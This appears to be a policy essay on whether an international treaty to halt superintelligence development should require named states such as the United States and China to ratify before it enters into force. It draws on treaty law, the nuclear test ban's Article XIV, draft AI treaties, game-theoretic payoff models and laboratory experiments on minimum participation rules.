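# Entry-into-force conditions that require named states to ratify an AI treaty

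## How treaties take effect, and what AI treaty drafts say about it

An entry-into-force condition is the clause in a treaty that sets when the treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have accepted it. Most such clauses require only a certain number of acceptances, from any states. A few contain a named-state condition, which keeps the treaty from taking effect until every state on a list, called the required states, has accepted it. Its appeal is that no state takes on the treaty's burdens while a powerful rival stays free of them. But it also gives each required state blocking power, the ability to keep the treaty out of force for everybody by doing nothing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which 44 named states must ratify, is still not in force.

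The choice matters for artificial intelligence because several groups have drafted treaties to prevent, or at least postpone, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks. Anyone who turns one of these drafts into a real treaty will have to write the entry-into-force clause, and the drafts offer little guidance on it.

### From an agreed text to a binding treaty

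The general rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The convention is itself a treaty, which opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force only in January 1980. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook by the UN's treaty lawyers, gives practical guidance on a treaty's closing articles, which normally include the conditions for entry into force.

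Negotiators begin by adopting a text. All the states that helped draw it up must consent, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule. Under the two-thirds rule, a conference can adopt a clause that makes a named state's ratification a condition for entry into force, even if that state objects. Adoption settles the wording but does not commit any state to carry out the treaty. Representatives then authenticate the text, usually by signing or initialling it, to establish the definitive version.

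Next, states sign the treaty. A treaty may make signature alone binding, but one with heavy obligations will normally require ratification as well. In that case, a state that signs has endorsed the text but can still decline to join.

Ratification is the formal act by which a state tells other states that it accepts a treaty as binding. It usually follows domestic approval, a separate step with its own politics. The European Union, for example, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of European states and is separate from the EU. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest reported in *Parliament approves EU signature of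 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing it. Some states call this act "acceptance" or "approval", and a state that never signed can usually join by "accession". Entry-into-force clauses generally count all of these together.

A state's ratification takes effect between states once that state hands over the document recording it. Two states can exchange documents directly. With more than a few, each state deposits its document with a depositary, the government or organisation that receives ratifications and announces entry into force. According to the *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO), the depositary for a treaty with few parties is normally the government on whose territory the states signed. For larger treaties, states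 tend to designate an international organisation or the UN Secretary-General.

Much of the depositary's work is checking and notifying, but it also has to determine whether the ratifications satisfy the entry-into-force condition, which can take more than counting. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on substances that deplete the ozone layer, required its ratifying states to represent two-thirds of "estimated global consumption" of those substances in 1986, but nobody had defined the phrase. The Secretary-General announced entry into force only after the parties had supplied information confirming that they exceeded the figure. A condition expressed as a share of the world's AI chips would raise a similar problem, and governments would probably be less willing to provide the data.

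Treaties normally enter into force some time after the last ratification they need. The delay runs from thirty days to twelve months in the United Nations handbook, and gives states time to pass laws and the depositary time to tell them the date of entry into force. On that date the ratifying states become parties. Until then they are only "contracting States" under the Vienna Convention, meaning that they have consented to the treaty but it does not yet bind them. A state that ratifies after the treaty enters into force becomes a party on the date it ratifies, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

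Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that never ratifies it, unless that state consents. This is the central issue for a treaty on superintelligence, because other states' ratifications, however many, cannot bind the one state that is building it.

### The rules that apply while a treaty is pending

Under Article 24(1) of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text provides or the negotiating states agree. International law sets no minimum number of ratifications and does not specify which states must ratify, so drafters can choose whatever condition they like.

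If the negotiating states choose nothing, the second paragraph supplies a severe default, under which the treaty enters into force only when all of them have consented to it. A negotiating state is any state that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, so the default makes every such state a required one. The UN's lawyers report in the handbook that this default has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General. Universal participation is too hard to achieve, so modern drafters write a condition instead.

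Under Article 24(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's provisions on authentication, consent, the depositary, and the manner and date of entry into force apply from the moment states adopt the text. The list of required states therefore applies from adoption, when hardly anything else in the treaty does. A bad list is also hard to fix by ordinary amendment, because Article 39 leaves amendment to the parties, and a treaty that is not in force has none. The negotiating states would have to reach a new agreement about entry into force, and they would probably include the holdout (a state with blocking power that does not ratify).

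What may states do in the meantime? Article 18 obliges them to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, on terms that differ between signatories and ratifiers:

- A state that has signed subject to ratification carries the duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.
- A state that has already ratified carries the duty while entry into force is pending, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed".

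The proviso about delay applies only to states that have ratified the treaty, not to those that have only signed it. The convention does not specify how long a delay is too long.

Under a named-state condition, Article 18 gives the least assurance when the wait for entry into force is longest. If a required state signs a superintelligence treaty but leaves it unratified for ten years, the states that ratified promptly can argue that the delay has released them from their duties under the article. The required state still has its duty as a signatory, but it can end that duty at any time by announcing that it will not join.

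The duty is limited in any case, because it only forbids acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A signatory would surely do that by building a superintelligence while the treaty was pending, but probably not by declining to declare its data centres. A single training run somewhat above the treaty's limit could be argued either way. States that want broader obligations to apply before entry into force must agree on provisional application, which Article 25 permits.

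### Four kinds of condition

Drafters have used four kinds of condition, and the United Nations handbook contains examples of each.

| Kind of condition | Example |
|---|---|
| A number of states | Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (2003): the ninetieth day after the fortieth ratification |
| Named states | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996): 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified |
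| A weighted threshold | International Copper Study Group (1989): acceptance by states with at least 80 per cent of trade in copper |
| A combination | Kyoto Protocol (1997): 55 ratifications, including industrialised states with at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |

The most common condition for entry into force is a set number of ratifications. A 1956 convention against slavery needed only two, while the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. ITCILO's *Final provisions of Conventions* also gives two as the standard at the International Labour Organization, except for one convention of 1919 and 18 of the 40 maritime conventions, which needed between 5 and 12. Any eligible states can make up the number, so no single state can block entry into force as long as more states are eligible than the number requires.

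According to the handbook, some environmental and disarmament treaties require more than a set number of ratifications because they need particular states from the outset. These are states with a significant interest in the subject, major financial contributors, or states crucial to carrying the treaty out. The handbook adds that this kind of requirement normally delays entry into force. Both the need for particular states and the likelihood of delay apply to AI treaties.

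A weighted threshold depends on the ratifying states' combined share of some quantity, such as trade, instead of their number. It can give a large state blocking power even if the treaty doesn't name that state. If ratifying states must account for 80 per cent of trade, any state with more than 20 per cent can block the treaty's entry into force alone.

Combined conditions vary the most. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 needed at least five exporting countries with 80 per cent of listed exports, and importing countries with 60 per cent of listed imports, so that it would not regulate one side of the market without the other. The agreement that founded the University for Peace needed ten states from more than one continent. A 1984 protocol on European air pollution needed nineteen states or organisations from inside the region it covered, so early ratifications by the United States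 and Canada did not count. Certain labour conventions require some of the ratifications to come from a list of named members. If a treaty needs only some of the states on its list, no single listed state can block entry into force, so the condition is much less strict than the test ban's rule.

The 1979 constitution of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization has an unusual entry-into-force condition that deserves drafters' attention. The constitution could take effect only after at least eighty states that had ratified it consulted each other and notified the depositary that they agreed to bring it into force. This let them see which other states had joined, and judge whether that was enough, before it took effect.

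### What the AI texts provide

Three draft treaties would limit advanced AI directly. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours an international halt. It gives a full text with commentary, much of it close to the book's draft. The third would place a global cap on the computation that developers may use to train an AI system. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a finished treaty that is now collecting ratifications,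 but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit superintelligence.

None of the four contains a named-state condition or a compute-weighted threshold, which would require ratifying states to hold a set share of the world's computing power for AI.

| Text | Condition for entry into force | Could it start without the US or China? |
|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It draft | None in the text | Not if they helped negotiate it, under the Vienna Convention's default |
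| Scher and colleagues | None in the text | Same as above |
| Global compute cap draft | 60 days after the second ratification | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Five ratifications, at least three from member states, then three months | Yes |

The gap in the first two drafts is surprising, because much in both depends on the date they enter into force. States have 120 days from that date to locate every cluster of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip; sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025.) Both drafts also schedule a first review conference three years after entry into force.

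The entry-into-force date also determines which training limit applies to an AI model. New training runs may use up to 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic unit of computation in training. Any further training of a model that existed before that date counts as "post-training", with a limit ten times lower. Existing models may be kept, whatever their size. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above 10^24 operations in mid-2025, and they concede that people will keep using the openly released ones. More large models can be built in every month between adoption and entry into force, so a condition that takes years to satisfy would do more harm here than in most fields.

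The closing articles of both drafts cover revision and withdrawal, but they contain no condition for entry into force and no procedure for signature or ratification. MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft, which covers all fifteen articles, lists no such condition either. Both groups offer their drafts as illustrations for negotiators to rework, and the If Anyone Builds It text says its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. If states adopted either text as it stands, the default in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention would apply, and every state that had negotiated the treaty would have to ratify it. If the United States and China negotiated alone, both would have to ratify, which is presumably what MIRI's team wants, but if a hundred governments took part, any one of them could keep the treaty out of force.

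The two drafts differ on governance. The If Anyone Builds It draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties and a fifteen-member Executive Council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the agency's head and granting special exemptions from the training limits need two-thirds. No member has a veto over these decisions, and a quorum is two-thirds of the council. The agency could therefore operate, at least on paper, with one or two of the great powers missing.

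The system in MIRI's later draft could not operate without both the United States and China. Its Executive Council "initially consists of" those two countries, and all its proactive decisions require consensus. Each member can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that runs the system day to day. The head of that body may tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Amendments take effect when the council agrees on them, without a vote of the other parties. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, in any member country, needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

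Most of the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would not work without both the United States and China. They write in their notes that no agreement would be viable unless both countries were party to it, but the articles do not include that requirement. A reader can infer from the institutions that both countries are indispensable, but a depositary cannot announce entry into force based on an inference. One sentence in the articles requiring both states by name would fix this.

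The draft also lacks an accession clause, although MIRI describes it as a bilateral agreement that other nations join later. Under Article 15 of the Vienna Convention, a state can accede only if the treaty provides for accession, the negotiating states otherwise agreed to it, or all the parties agree afterwards. Without a clause, late joiners may therefore need the consent of every existing party. A second omission concerns Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues do not expect Taiwan to become an ordinary party. They suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, much as it does with nuclear safeguards. Under that approach, an entry condition that counts or names ratifying states cannot cover Taiwan.

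MIRI's team outlines a staged route to the agreement, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The two governments start with a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then set up secure channels, exchange confidential disclosures each year and notify each other of major training runs. In the third stage, they negotiate the limits and test methods of checking compliance. The fourth stage is the formal agreement, but the plan has only a single line about implementing its measures and no rule about who must ratify first. This sequence would probably lower the risk of a holdout, because the two governments would have tried out verification together before ratifying. Some risk would remain, because the people who approve a treaty are often not the ones who negotiated it, and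 sometimes belong to a different party.

A more awkward problem is that the measures both drafts use to discourage states from staying out apply only once the treaty is in force. The drafts deny non-parties access to AI chips and chip-making equipment and, as a last resort, authorise parties to use force against any state that is developing superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. If a state whose ratification is required refuses to join, the treaty does not take effect, and neither do the measures that might have persuaded that state to ratify.

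The global compute cap draft has the fullest final clauses of the three. It is open for signature by all states, provides for ratification and accession, designates the UN Secretary-General as depositary, and enters into force 60 days after the second ratification. Any two states could therefore bring it into force, which is about as far from a named-state condition as a multilateral treaty can get. If neither had an advanced AI industry, the cap would not restrain anyone close to reaching it. An early start would still give the parties a working forum, because the draft calls for at least one conference a year in Geneva to review the thresholds and commits the parties to negotiate an agency to enforce them. Whether that is worth having without the leading AI powers depends on how likely they are to join a treaty already in force.

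By contrast, researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, write that their proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would need to include the United States and China to be effective. Under the treaty, a network of government AI safety institutes could pause AI development when they judged the risk unacceptable. A drafter would still have to decide whether to make ratification by the two countries a legal condition for entry into force.

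The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these texts with a record to examine. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify the convention, including at least three of the Council's member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, the three months would run out on 10 April and the convention would take effect on 1 May. By combining a number with a category, the rule guarantees a core of European members without giving any one of them the power to block the treaty.

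Even so, progress has been slow. The first ratification, by the EU, came in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026), including every G7 member. A Council of Europe leaflet still lists one ratification. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the convention then needed four more ratifications, three of them from members. The convention imposes far lighter duties than a halt to superintelligence would, and no government could veto its entry into force.

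## Decide whether the treaty should wait for particular states

The main reason to wait for particular states is what a country would lose by stopping alone. A cap on training runs would reduce its revenue and military options, and the leading country would also lose its lead. If the cap didn't bind a rival, the country would probably get little in return. A named-state condition lets it ratify early without that risk. The negotiators of the nuclear test ban reasoned in much the same way.

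Superintelligence adds another reason to wait, because a halt to its development could fail completely if one capable state stayed out. Most treaties do some good even with partial membership. Pollution falls, for example, if half the world's polluters cut their emissions. Scher argued in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so the treaty has to cover the globe. MIRI added in a November 2025 essay that a partial halt slows the most cautious developers while the reckless ones race ahead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants a deal among all major world powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

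### How much time a partial halt would buy

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Under a US–China agreement without global enforcement, the next-closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates measure only the time needed to reach the point where the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much longer that developer would then need to build superintelligence.

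Newer estimates of the first figure are mostly longer. *The Scramble: Getting in Position to Pace the Frontier*, a 2026 essay, puts China about six months behind the American frontier, but its guess is that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses 12 months for a follower six months behind.

Catching up would take longer than the lead itself because a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. In Gan's simplest version, the follower's own research closes an amount *a* of the gap each month, and learning from the leader closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap. If the leader halts with a gap of *G*, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months. When learning from the leader supplies four-fifths of the follower's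 progress, this is about twice the original lead.

Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so it is not independent evidence. The model is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on assumptions about the follower. A follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in 6 months, and one that also has the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee that China's best models trailed American ones by "several months or more". A US-only halt therefore seems likely to gain between a few months and a little over a year. None of the newer works revises the estimate of a couple of years for a US–China halt.

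### What the clause changes between two states

Suppose two states can each stop or race. Each gets 3 if both stop and 1 if both race. A state that stops alone gets 0. The reward for racing alone is harder to guess, so we will try two values, 2 and 4. Assume for now that both states obey a treaty if one is in force, and that both race otherwise.

The table gives one state's payoff from ratifying or refusing, depending on what the other state does.

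| Rule and choice | Other state ratifies | Other state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty binds each state as it ratifies: ratify | 3 | 0 |
| Treaty binds each state as it ratifies: refuse | 2 or 4 | 1 |
| Treaty binds only when both ratify: ratify | 3 | 1 |
| Treaty binds only when both ratify: refuse | 1 | 1 |

If the treaty binds each state as it ratifies, a state that ratifies risks being bound while the other races ahead. If racing alone is worth 2, a state should ratify only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to ratify too, but if racing alone is worth 4, it should not ratify, whatever the other does.

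Under the named-state condition, the treaty can no longer bind one state while the other stays free. A state that ratifies gets 3 if the other ratifies and 1 if it doesn't, while a state that refuses always gets 1. Ratifying is therefore never worse than refusing, whether racing alone is worth 2 or 4.

Even if ratifying is never worse than refusing, a state gains nothing by ratifying when it expects the other to refuse, so both can hold out indefinitely. Ratifying also does a government some political harm. If the fight in the legislature lowers its payoff by 0.5, it should ratify only when it thinks the other has more than a 25 per cent chance of ratifying. Each government then has a reason to let the other go first.

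The clause also does not deter cheating. Once the treaty is in force, a state that secretly resumes racing trades a payoff of 3 for the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is 2, neither state has a reason to cheat, and the treaty needs little enforcement. If it is 4, each state gains by cheating, and the entry condition doesn't help because both states have already met it. The prospect of cheating also discourages ratification, because a government that expects to be cheated expects 0 from the treaty, not 3, and would do better to refuse. The value of conditional entry therefore depends on the inspections that follow it.

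Inspections must catch cheaters at least one-third of the time for honesty to do as well as cheating, assuming the other state resumes racing whenever it catches a cheater in time. A caught cheater then gets 1, so with a probability *q* of being caught, cheating yields 4 − 3*q* on average, which falls to honesty's payoff of 3 when *q* is one-third. Gan's game has the same structure with slightly different payoffs, and its threshold is about 32 per cent.

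But inspections cost money, and neither state will pay more for them than it gains from the treaty. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme launched later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months after two years. Deterring it therefore requires increasingly expensive inspections, and after month 18.9 they cost more than the treaty is worth. Halving the price of inspections would extend the treaty to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the treaty from starting. Gan chose the payoffs and the price for illustration, so the general trend matters more than the exact dates.

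### Which game governments think they are playing

The payoff a government assigns to racing alone depends mostly on whether it believes it could control what it built. Scher pointed out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A government that expected that outcome would put the payoff at 2 or lower, while one that expected to keep control and then dominate its rivals would put it at 4 or higher.

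Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled this choice with a leading state and a lagging one. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. They found four situations:

- **Safe harmony:** both states fear catastrophe enough to pause anyway, so they hardly need an entry condition.
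- **Trust:** each will pause if the other does, as when racing alone pays 2. A named-state condition is close to ideal here.
- **Preemption:** both race for fear of being overtaken, as when racing alone pays 4. This is most likely when the two are nearly level. The condition can get them into the treaty, but only strong inspections will keep them honest.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses regardless, and the laggard races to overtake it.

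Subversion exposes a weakness in named-state conditions, which push a required state to ratify only through the prospect that everyone else will race without the treaty. If the laggard knows that the leader is too frightened to race, it can refuse to ratify and still benefit from the leader's restraint. Gan found a similar problem. When a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of inspection deters cheating. In that scenario, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research.

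The governments most alarmed by superintelligence may therefore get the least leverage from a named-state condition. They would have to rely on other kinds of pressure, such as denying chips to states that refuse to ratify.

### Free-riders and holdouts

If a third state, C, is not on the list, the treaty takes effect once A and B ratify. C gets 3 if it joins and stops, but 4 if it stays out, because it benefits from the others' restraint while its own companies keep selling AI. C will therefore stay out. In *Not It*, McEvoy describes this as the normal result of a coalition that doesn't need everyone. If A and B put C on the list, C gets 3 with the treaty and 1 without it, so it should ratify.

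Whether C belongs on the list depends on how A and B would fare under the treaty without it. If C is far from the frontier and A and B would still get 2.5 each with C outside, requiring C would risk a good treaty for an improvement of 0.5. C might also refuse to ratify because it expects A and B to rewrite the clause rather than lose the treaty, and it would probably be right. But if C could soon build superintelligence itself, A and B might get 0 by stopping without it, which is worse than having no treaty. A workable rule is to require a state's ratification only if the others would rather have no treaty than be bound without that state.

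Even a state that passes this test can misuse its position. Suppose B is behind and expects to catch up after another year of racing. It thinks a treaty signed then would be worth 3.5 to B and 2.5 to A, compared with 3 to each if B ratifies today, and it puts the risk of catastrophe during the year at 10 per cent. Counting a catastrophe as 0, waiting is worth 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 to B, so B will delay, and it would do so at any risk below about 14 per cent. B can delay simply by leaving the text in a parliamentary committee. The delay reduces the treaty's expected value to A from 3 to 2.25.

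B may instead want something in return for ratifying. A gains 2 when the treaty takes effect, so B can demand concessions worth almost that much, perhaps relaxed export controls or a compromise in an unrelated dispute. Requiring more states makes this worse. If five required states each gain 2 and four have ratified, the fifth can ask the others for up to 8 between them. Each required state would like to ratify last, so each has a reason to stall.

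B also forgoes 2 for as long as it holds out, which limits this leverage. The most dangerous state to name is therefore one that cares little whether the treaty exists. A waiver clause, which lets a ratifying state start early, also reduces the leverage but gives up some of the protection.

### Theory and experiments on minimum participation

Economists have studied such conditions, which they call minimum participation rules, mainly for environmental treaties. They usually start with a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute to it. Suppose each of *n* states can contribute one unit. A unit costs its contributor *c* and gives every state a benefit of *b*, where *b* is less than *c* but *nb* is greater than *c*. No state will contribute alone, yet all would gain if all contributed. A coalition of *s* states is worthwhile for its members once *bs* is at least *c*.

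Economists call a coalition stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Scott Barrett and others applied this kind of analysis to environmental agreements in the 1990s. *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) explains that if states are identical, the only stable coalition is the smallest worthwhile one. In a larger group, any member can leave, saving *c* and losing only *b*, while the rest carry on.

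A minimum participation rule changes that calculation. If the treaty needs all *n* states, a state that leaves makes it collapse and loses its own share of the benefit. In 1993, Black, Levi and de Meza proposed minimum participation to tackle the greenhouse effect. According to Gan's summary, Barrett later argued that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make it worthwhile for each state both to join and to comply.

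Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003; journal version 2009) model countries that have an incentive to free-ride and that choose a minimum level of participation before deciding whether to join. The countries adopt a minimum that affects the outcome, and some of them form a coalition. The model explains why all countries in a negotiation often agree to a minimum even when some don't intend to sign. Presumably the states that plan to stay out still want the others' coalition to be large. So a state's vote for the clause isn't a sign that it will ratify.

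In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) tested in a laboratory how people behave under such rules. They put 72 people into groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round, the group voted on how many members an agreement needed, and then each person decided whether to join. If enough joined, the members contributed automatically.

In half the groups, every contribution was valuable, so the best outcome needed all six players. In the other half, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so three members were enough and the other three could free-ride. Where payoffs were equal, each member of a three-person agreement earned 13.5, while each free-rider earned 23.5. Everyone earned 10 if no agreement formed.

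| Result | All six needed | Three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group chose the best minimum | 71.7% | 49.2% |
| Agreements formed when it did | 95% | 47% |
| Rounds with an agreement of any size | 85% | 47.5% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The rule worked very well when everybody had to join, whereas similar experiments without a minimum had reached between 22 and 60.5 per cent of maximum earnings. Agreements often failed when the rule left room for free-riders. Groups chose a minimum of three in 59 rounds, and the agreement failed in 31 of them. In 29 of those failures, a player whose membership was decisive refused to join, even though joining would have paid more than having no agreement. Eighteen of those refusals came from players who had voted for a minimum of three. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality: some people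 would rather earn 10 along with everybody else than earn 13.5 while others earn 23.5. Their published article, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), reports the same pattern.

For superintelligence, this suggests that a rule requiring ratification by every state able to undo the halt would work better than one requiring only some of them to ratify. It gives no reason to require ratification by other states. The evidence is limited, because the 2011 results come from only six groups in each column, playing the same game repeatedly. The players had a minute to choose and could see each other's decisions in real time. Nobody could profit from delay or demand a payment, so we can't use the 95 per cent figure to predict how a government with blocking power would behave.

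Players in that experiment also could not cheat, but McEvoy and colleagues allowed cheating in their 2008 study, which used groups of ten. When an agreement needed three members and contributions were automatic, one formed in 96.2 per cent of rounds. When it needed six and members could break their promise, one formed in only 53.8 per cent, and 31.6 per cent of members' decisions were to cheat. They cheated even though the expected fine was 4.8 and the gain from cheating was 4, so they could expect to lose by it. Requiring all ten players to join made agreements more frequent and raised total contributions significantly, but it left the rate of cheating unchanged. This result is about as close as a laboratory comes to the two-state example.

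### The case for starting with whoever is willing

The simple payoffs leave out the harm from delay, which is large when AI development is this fast. *The Scramble* notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. A president who became seriously worried about superintelligence would want a deal within weeks, so the essay proposes a rough interim deal, based mostly on executive action, to allow about three months to prepare a durable one. A treaty that required a full set of ratifications could take effect too late.

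A leading state can also go first for a while without losing its lead. In Gan's scenario, with both countries racing, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, the risk falls to 29 per cent. If both pause for 12 months, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27 per cent. A joint pause helps more when it lasts longer. The leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for more than a year, but a joint pause of two years lowers the risk to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends once either one completes its development safely. If the follower's programme stays dangerous afterwards, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79 per cent.

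Starting without a rival state may even slow that rival. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy from and less worth stealing. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2040*, US and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the reverse order might be better. The United States could set its limits at the strictest level that kept it ahead of China, tighten them if China reciprocated and relax them if China accelerated. This would give a country much of the protection of an entry condition without making it wait for other states. A right to withdraw from a treaty offers similar protection.

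A treaty already in force could also attract states that didn't join at first. MIRI writes that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker" if the members control the supply of AI chips. That supply depends on Taiwan's factories, the American companies that design most of the chips, and the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Members could withhold chips from outsiders, ban imports of their AI services, and offer newcomers supervised computing power and technical help. Joining would also get cheaper over time because the founders would pay for the early monitoring work, while outsiders' existing chips would wear out.

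The case against waiting is strong, but the evidence supports a narrower version of it. MIRI expects both the United States and China to join the coalition early, so it argues only against waiting for other states. A coalition of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands without China would control most of the supply chain, but China would keep the chips it already has. Gan estimates that such a coalition would have modest effects. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, roughly what hardware restrictions might do, would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving what it learns from the leader would lengthen it to 14.9. A coalition without the United States would be weaker still, because the country at the frontier would be outside it.

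Going first can also increase the risk. Gan tested a monthly ceiling on risk, which slows the leader most in the last and most dangerous stage of development. When Gan ignored the follower, the ceiling cut the risk from the leader's programme from 75 to 65 per cent. But with the follower racing, it raised the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower caught up when AI was most dangerous.

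### What must be true of AI for each case to hold

The main disagreement is about how much computing power superintelligence will need. If it takes hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, only a few states could build it, and the states that control chip production could hold back most of the others without their consent. The treaty would then have to wait only for states that already have the chips. If far fewer chips are enough, more states could undo a halt, and the members' control over supply matters less.

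MIRI published an analysis in December 2025 suggesting that the computing power needed to match an existing AI model might fall by a factor of 60 each year, much faster than many had expected. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take under 2 × 10^22 a year later. More states would then be dangerous if left outside the treaty, which argues for including them, but a treaty that needed all of them to ratify would probably never enter into force. Members would have to deal with most outsiders through inspection, pressure and, in the drafts discussed earlier, force.

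Waiting for the required states is reasonable if they can ratify well before anyone gets close to superintelligence. Members can also reasonably start without an absent state if their lead over it is longer than the time it takes to bring that state in. With a lead of about a year, the United States could begin a halt before China ratified, but it could not sustain the halt if ratification took several years.

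On the present evidence, a treaty that stops frontier development should wait for both the United States and China. Either one could undo the halt within about a year, and neither is likely to accept a long halt while the other is free to continue. The case for naming any other state is much weaker. If the next-closest developer is a couple of years behind, the two governments would have time to bring its country in or cut off its chip supply, and they would lose more by giving that country a veto than by leaving it out. Willing states also have little reason to delay the treaty's lighter duties, such as registering data centres, training inspectors and setting up an agency, because these do not expose a country to being overtaken.

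## Learn from the nuclear test ban, which 44 named states must ratify

A superintelligence treaty that could not take effect until the United States and China ratified it would share a condition with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. Both countries signed the test ban on the day it opened, 24 September 1996, but thirty years later neither has ratified it. The test ban also requires ratification by 42 other named states, 35 of which have ratified it.

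### What Article XIV requires

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after every state in its Annex 2 has deposited a ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. It has no waiver clause and no lower fallback threshold. If three years pass without entry into force, the states that have ratified may call a conference to discuss how to speed up ratification.

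Annex 2 lists the 44 states that met two conditions. On 18 June 1996, each belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum in Geneva where governments negotiated the treaty, and each took part in that year's session. Each also appeared in one of two tables, one for power reactors and one for research reactors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, explains that diplomats prefer not to name countries directly in such clauses, so they borrow a list drawn up for another purpose.

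Although the criteria were borrowed, negotiators could still influence which states they covered. The conference had admitted 23 new members, including Israel, only the day before the cut-off. The participation requirement excluded Yugoslavia, which the conference had barred from its sessions, and Iraq. According to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history by a campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to hold up the treaty. The negotiators therefore understood that a named state could block the treaty, but they still gave 44 states that power.

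### How eight states became 44

The negotiators cared mainly about eight states. Five were the nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had nuclear capabilities and had never joined that treaty. Nearly every other state had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so a test ban added little to their duties.

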